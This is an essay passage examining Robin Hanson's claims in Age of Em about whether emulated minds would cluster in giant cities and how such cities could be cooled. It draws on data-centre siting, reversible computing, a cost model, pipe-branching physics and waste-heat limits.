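Hanson's book offers thin evidence that the benefits of agglomeration would continue for ems. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review in the journal Futures, notes that Hanson supports the claim on page 215 by citing a press article about Amazon's large data centres. Baum accepts that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but says this does not necessarily follow from the size of the data centres. He gives the argument as an example of strained extrapolation in a book whose use of social science he mostly welcomes.

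In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that he has taught urban economics and that economists understand many of the forces for and against clumping in some detail. He expects travel congestion, a main force against clumping, to shrink greatly, while most of the forces for it stay strong. He therefore calls it "a quite safe prediction" that ems would gather in cities. His reply does not address the Amazon article.

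That argument is better than the citation, but Baum doubted whether those forces would stay strong, and some would hold up better than others. Shared power lines and cooling plants would still save money. Nearby suppliers of physical parts would matter more than they do now, because deliveries would seem so slow to a kilo-em. Big cities also help firms find the right workers, but that would matter less to an em firm, which could order another copy of a worker. Ems would probably still cluster to some degree, but how much is harder to predict.

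Data centres show where computers go when nobody has to live beside them, and they cluster. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) reports that twenty markets hold 60 percent of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that cloud and AI companies use. Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing alone hold 17 percent. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* finds that nine in ten American data centres are within five miles of another, well inside the kilo-em's limit. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) maps the country in 4,348 cells and shows hyperscale sites in only 40.

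The reasons for gathering have more to do with shared equipment than with neighbours learning from one another. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025) models the grid that serves Virginia and much of the surrounding region. If demand for AI is high, its plan for 2040 puts 32.5 gigawatts of data centres in the Virginia zone, more than five times as much as in any other zone. Part of the reason is Virginia's fibre networks, undersea cables and well-connected transmission grid.

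Data centre construction is moving away from the old hubs. Pew reports that 87 percent of existing American data centres are in urban areas, but 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas and 39 percent are in counties that have none today. According to Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* (2026), Texas and the Midwest had 33 percent of American hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025 and will get 53 percent of future capacity, as developers look for power. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) instead describes a move from scattered sites near users to concentrated clusters of AI hardware. Both can be true, since developers can leave the old hubs and still build close together somewhere else. Microsoft and Oracle are drawn to favourable rules and taxes, while Google and Meta are drawn to renewable energy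 and good connections.

Established data center hubs now suffer from crowding, even without commuter traffic. Georgetown University's Steers Center says that waiting for a grid connection can add three to ten years to a project, which is longer than Hanson expects the whole em era to last. Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers* (2026) finds that developers are choosing non-urban areas to avoid local opposition and rising utility costs. Virginia Business reports that approvals have become harder to get in Loudoun County, at the center of the Northern Virginia cluster, and that one developer founded his company specifically to build elsewhere.

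By mid-November 2026, American voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres that year, 46 of them in favour of limits (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The council of Edmond, Oklahoma, then voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium to the end of June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Ems might have more political power than today's computers do, but the first em cities would still have to win over human neighbours.

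Most of these buildings serve people, who barely notice a delay of a few hundredths of a second. The buildings' locations are therefore a fair guide to where slow ems would live, which is wherever power is cheap and the neighbours agree. High-frequency trading firms are a closer match for kilo-ems. They pay to put their computers beside an exchange's own machines because microseconds can decide who trades first. These computers cluster tightly around exchanges near New York, Chicago, London and other financial centres, but they have never all moved to one centre.

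## Heat, cooling and density

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a city packed with them needs cooling throughout. Cooling seems to get harder as the city grows. A city that becomes ten times as wide, as long and as tall holds a thousand times as much hardware but has only a hundred times as much surface, so each square metre of surface has to let out ten times as much heat. Hanson answers that future computers will give off less heat and that well-designed pipes will carry away the rest.

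### Computers that run backward

Some of a computer's heat comes from losing information. If a machine adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4, nobody can tell whether it started with 2 and 2 or with 1 and 3. As Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for every bit it erases. At room temperature, this is about 0.018 electronvolts. Reversible computing avoids most of this heat. The computer calculates forward, stores the answer, then runs the calculation backward to clear its memory without erasing anything.

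Reversible circuits still heat up whenever a voltage changes, and more so when it changes faster. According to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*, the conventional view is that the energy lost is proportional to speed. At half speed, a chip gives off half as much heat per operation and does half as many operations per second, so it produces a quarter as much heat per second. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, gives the same figure in an article by FirstPrinciples.

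Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expected ordinary chips to reach Landauer's minimum around 2035, after which only reversible designs could save more energy. Ordinary chips will probably never get close to that minimum. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2022) project about 5,000 electronvolts per logic bit around 2033 and a practical limit near 500, which is still almost 30,000 times Landauer's minimum. This barely weakens Hanson's argument, because chipmakers will have a reason to switch to reversible designs as soon as ordinary chips stop improving. But in 2025 the company Vaire was still working on a commercial reversible chip.

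### Half the budget

Suppose a firm runs N processors at speed s, so that the value of their work is Ns. Each processor costs p to buy and house, whatever its speed. Its energy and cooling cost qs², because heat per second rises with the square of speed. The total cost is

C = pN + qNs²,

and the cost per unit of value is

C / Ns = p/s + qs.

Running too slowly wastes hardware and running too fast wastes energy, so the cheapest speed lies in between, at s = √(p/q). At that speed both cost terms equal √(pq), so half the budget pays for hardware and half for energy and cooling.

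If p is 4 and q is 1, the best speed is 2, and each unit of work costs 4, with 2 for hardware and 2 for energy and cooling. The total rises to 5 at both speed 1 (4 + 1) and speed 4 (1 + 4), so running at half or twice the best speed raises costs by only 25 percent.

The even split depends on energy and cooling costs growing as the square of speed. If they grew as the cube, they would take a third of the budget. If the processors still had to erase some bits, slowing down would not remove the heat from erasing them, and energy and cooling would take more than half of the budget.

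The lowest possible cost per unit of value is 2√(pq), so if hardware becomes a hundred times cheaper, computing becomes only ten times cheaper and each processor runs at a tenth of its former speed. Ems could still think fast, because a brain does many things at once and engineers could spread its emulation over many slow processors.

### Half the volume

Hanson predicts that pipes would fill roughly half the city. He can imagine compact ways to make and move power, such as thorium reactors and superconducting cables, but no similar improvement in moving heat. He therefore expects cooling to take up most of the other half of the budget, and most cooling costs to come from pipes and the space they occupy.

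Even if he is right about that, equal budgets for hardware and cooling give equal volumes only if the same fraction of each is spent on space. If space takes 10 percent of the hardware budget and 30 percent of the energy and cooling budget, pipes would fill three quarters of the city, or one quarter if the percentages were reversed. Half is a reasonable guess, but the cost proof does not establish it.

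### Branching pipes

A city's cooling system has a main pipe that divides in two, and each branch divides again until a small pipe reaches every rack. A matching set of pipes collects the hot fluid. Hanson relies on the work of Adrian Bejan, a mechanical engineer at Duke University, who finds in *Constructal theory of organization in nature* (2002) that smoothly flowing fluid meets the least resistance when each branch is about 0.79 times as wide and as long as the pipe it came from. Two such branches have the same total volume as their parent, since 2 × 0.79³ is about 1. The fluid also loses the same amount of pressure at each level of branching.

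When the city doubles in volume, each half keeps its old pipes, and builders add one larger level to join them. The new level takes up the same share of the city as each earlier one, so the pipes' total share grows with the logarithm of the city's volume. Hanson calls the design fractal. *The constructal law of organization in nature* reserves that word for patterns that branch forever, and these pipes stop at a smallest size.

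Hanson argues that the gains from city size must eventually exceed the loss of space to pipes, because each doubling of city size raises output per unit of volume by a constant percentage but raises the pipes' share of the volume by only a constant amount. An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the size of the gain. Suppose pipes fill 20 percent of a city of one cubic kilometre, and each doubling adds 2 percentage points. Hardware fills the rest, and its output per unit of volume rises with each doubling by either 10 percent, Hanson's figure, or 3 percent, which is closer to what most economists find.

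| City volume (km³) | Share in pipes | Output per km³, 10% gain | Output per km³, 3% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 32% | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| About 1,000 | 40% | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| About 1 million | 60% | 3.36 | 0.90 |
| About 1 billion | 80% | 4.36 | 0.61 |
| About 1 trillion | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With the smaller gain, growth barely covers the cost of the pipes it requires. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that, with either gain, pipes eventually fill the whole city. The reply, in the comments on *City Travel Scaling*, was that engineers can also change other things, such as pressure, so that the cost keeps growing slowly but the pipes never crowd out the hardware. The objection hardly matters in this example, since a trillion cubic kilometres is about the volume of the Earth.

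Turbulence is a more serious problem. Hanson says the logarithm rule also covers turbulent flow, which occurs in large water mains, but the rule fails for a city that grows equally in all directions. The pressure lost in a turbulent pipe is roughly proportional to its length times the square of the flow, divided by the fifth power of its diameter. A pipe that serves twice the volume of city carries twice the flow over 1.26 times the length, so it needs 1.38 times the diameter to keep the pressure loss the same. The city has half as many of these larger pipes, but each takes up 2.4 times the space, so every new level takes about 20 percent more space than the one before.

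*Engines of Parsimony* (2020) derives a more general limit by assuming that only so much heat can pass through each square metre of surface. The most computing a region can sustain then grows with its surface area A for ordinary computers, and with √(AV) for reversible ones, where V is its volume. Each doubling of volume therefore cuts reversible computing per unit of volume by 11 percent, enough to cancel Hanson's 10 percent gain in output. Branching pipes can get around the limit only while engineers keep making the fluid move faster. In Bejan's design, the fluid's speed in the main pipe doubles each time the city's width doubles.

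Animals have branching pipes too, and their metabolism grows only as about the 3/4 power of their mass. The physicist Geoffrey West attributes this to the limits of those pipes. If cities had the same limits, the heat they could remove per unit of volume would fall by 16 percent with each doubling of volume. In *City Travel Scaling*, Hanson replies that if West is right, evolution never found the better designs that engineers now have. Bejan's work suggests a better reply, because he derives the same 3/4 power from arteries and veins that run side by side, so that heat passes between them and stays in the body. Builders of an em city would want the heat to leave, and could insulate the hot pipes from the cold ones.

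A commenter on *A Future Of Pipes* objected that volume grows as the cube of width only if a city gets taller as it spreads. If the height stays fixed and pipes can enter from above or below, each square metre needs the same cooling however wide the city gets. But kilo-ems need to be within about 15 km of one another to meet easily, so their cities would soon have to grow upward.

### Where the heat goes

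Hanson says cooling does not limit a city's size, provided the city has big reservoirs of cool air or water around it. To estimate roughly how big these would have to be, suppose a trillion kilo-ems live in a round city 15 km across and 1 km tall. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a kilo-em that was no more efficient would use 20 kilowatts, and the whole city 20,000 terawatts. That is about a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses now, and a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. It would warm the planet by around 10 °C or more.

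Hanson expects ems on reversible hardware to use much less energy than human brains do at the same speed. If they used a hundredth as much, the city would give off 200 terawatts of heat. He suggests pumping in a slurry of ice and water and taking out water near boiling point. If the slurry were half ice, the city would need about 350,000 cubic metres per second, roughly 1.7 times the flow of the Amazon. The main pipes would fill less than 1 percent of the city if the water flowed at 5 metres per second, so the plumbing inside the city would be much easier than finding that much cold water and somewhere to put it once it was hot.

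Unless the city is somewhere very cold, making the ice also requires refrigeration plants, which give off the heat they remove plus the heat from their own machinery.

All this heat must eventually leave the Earth. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that if a civilisation's energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, its waste heat makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years. A thousand years of such growth is just over fourteen doublings. If an economy doubled every month and its energy use grew at the same pace, its energy use would increase that much in little more than a year, within the era Hanson describes.

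Reversible computing does not by itself prevent this, because in Hanson's cost proof energy and cooling take half the budget however large the economy becomes. As cool places ran short, q would rise and firms would run their processors more slowly. This would produce less heat, but a fourfold rise in q would double the cost of each unit of work. This global limit would apply to the em economy whether its members lived in one city or a thousand, while the limit specific to giant cities is the supply of cold water nearby.

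### The physical city

The hardware would be about as hot as the near-boiling water leaving the pipes. Hanson's earlier post *Em City By Combo Auction* describes an even hotter centre, with air cooling at the edge of the city, water cooling closer in and perhaps molten salt in the middle. The ice in the slurry helps because it absorbs heat as it melts without getting warmer. A kilogram of half-frozen slurry that leaves near boiling point carries away about thirteen times as much heat as a kilogram of water that warms by 10 °C. Some buildings already use ice for cooling on a small scale. The American Ceramic Society describes systems that freeze water at night, when electricity is cheap, and use the ice to cool the building the next day.

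Hanson expects builders to assemble em buildings quickly from modular units and to replace them sooner than people replace buildings today. They would link tall buildings into a lattice to resist the wind, and would worry less about earthquakes. They would put lighter computers on the upper floors to reduce the structural load. *Infrastructure* adds that city utilities might control humidity, dust and vibration across whole districts, perhaps under domes. The temperatures, pressures and chemicals inside could be dangerous enough to keep ordinary humans out of most of the city.

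A firm that installs hotter hardware in the centre needs extra pipe capacity all the way to the edge, which affects its neighbours. Hanson would settle these conflicts by auction. In *City By Combo Auction*, he explains how this might work in an ordinary city. Everyone bids for packages of land and services, and a computer looks for the set of compatible bids with the highest total value. An em firm might bid for 1,000 cubic metres within 2 km of its main supplier, with a megawatt each of power and cooling, and pay nothing unless it got the whole package. Bids could also specify vibration, structural support and the risk of an explosion. Utility companies would bid to supply the power and cooling.

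A good auction would make a firm pay for the pipe space it takes from others, but the number of possible combinations of bids grows rapidly with the number of bids. Hanson suggests letting calculators compete to find the best combination, while one commenter preferred bids at a price per unit, which standard methods could handle more easily. Large pipes also have to be installed before the tenants who will need them arrive, so Hanson proposes options on future space, with compensation if the city takes them back. It is hard to say how reliable these promises would be in a city that might double in size within months.

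### Data centres today

Cooling has become a large business of its own. A writer for the anthropology blog CASTAC visited a trade fair in Frankfurt where many booths sold only cooling equipment. Some showed tiny tubes that bring water directly to each chip, and others showed tanks that hold entire servers in liquid.

Engineers can already cool very dense hardware by bringing water to the chip. Nvidia's racks of 72 AI chips draw roughly 130 kilowatts in about 1.5 cubic metres, or nearly 90 kilowatts per cubic metre. The city of a trillion efficient kilo-ems would average only about 1.1 kilowatts per cubic metre. The difficulty is the amount of hardware in one place. The largest AI campuses are built for about a gigawatt and have open air around every building. The em city would give off as much heat as 200,000 such campuses packed together.

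Today's cooling water typically enters a rack lukewarm and leaves about 10 °C warmer, so it carries far less heat per kilogram than Hanson's slurry would. Spending is also far from evenly split between hardware and the power and cooling to run it. If a 130-kilowatt rack costs $3 million and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of power costs about $460,000, or 15 percent of the rack's price. Cooling equipment and buildings add to this, but the owner still has good reason to run such expensive chips at close to full speed. Hanson's even split requires reversible chips, which save much more energy when slowed down.
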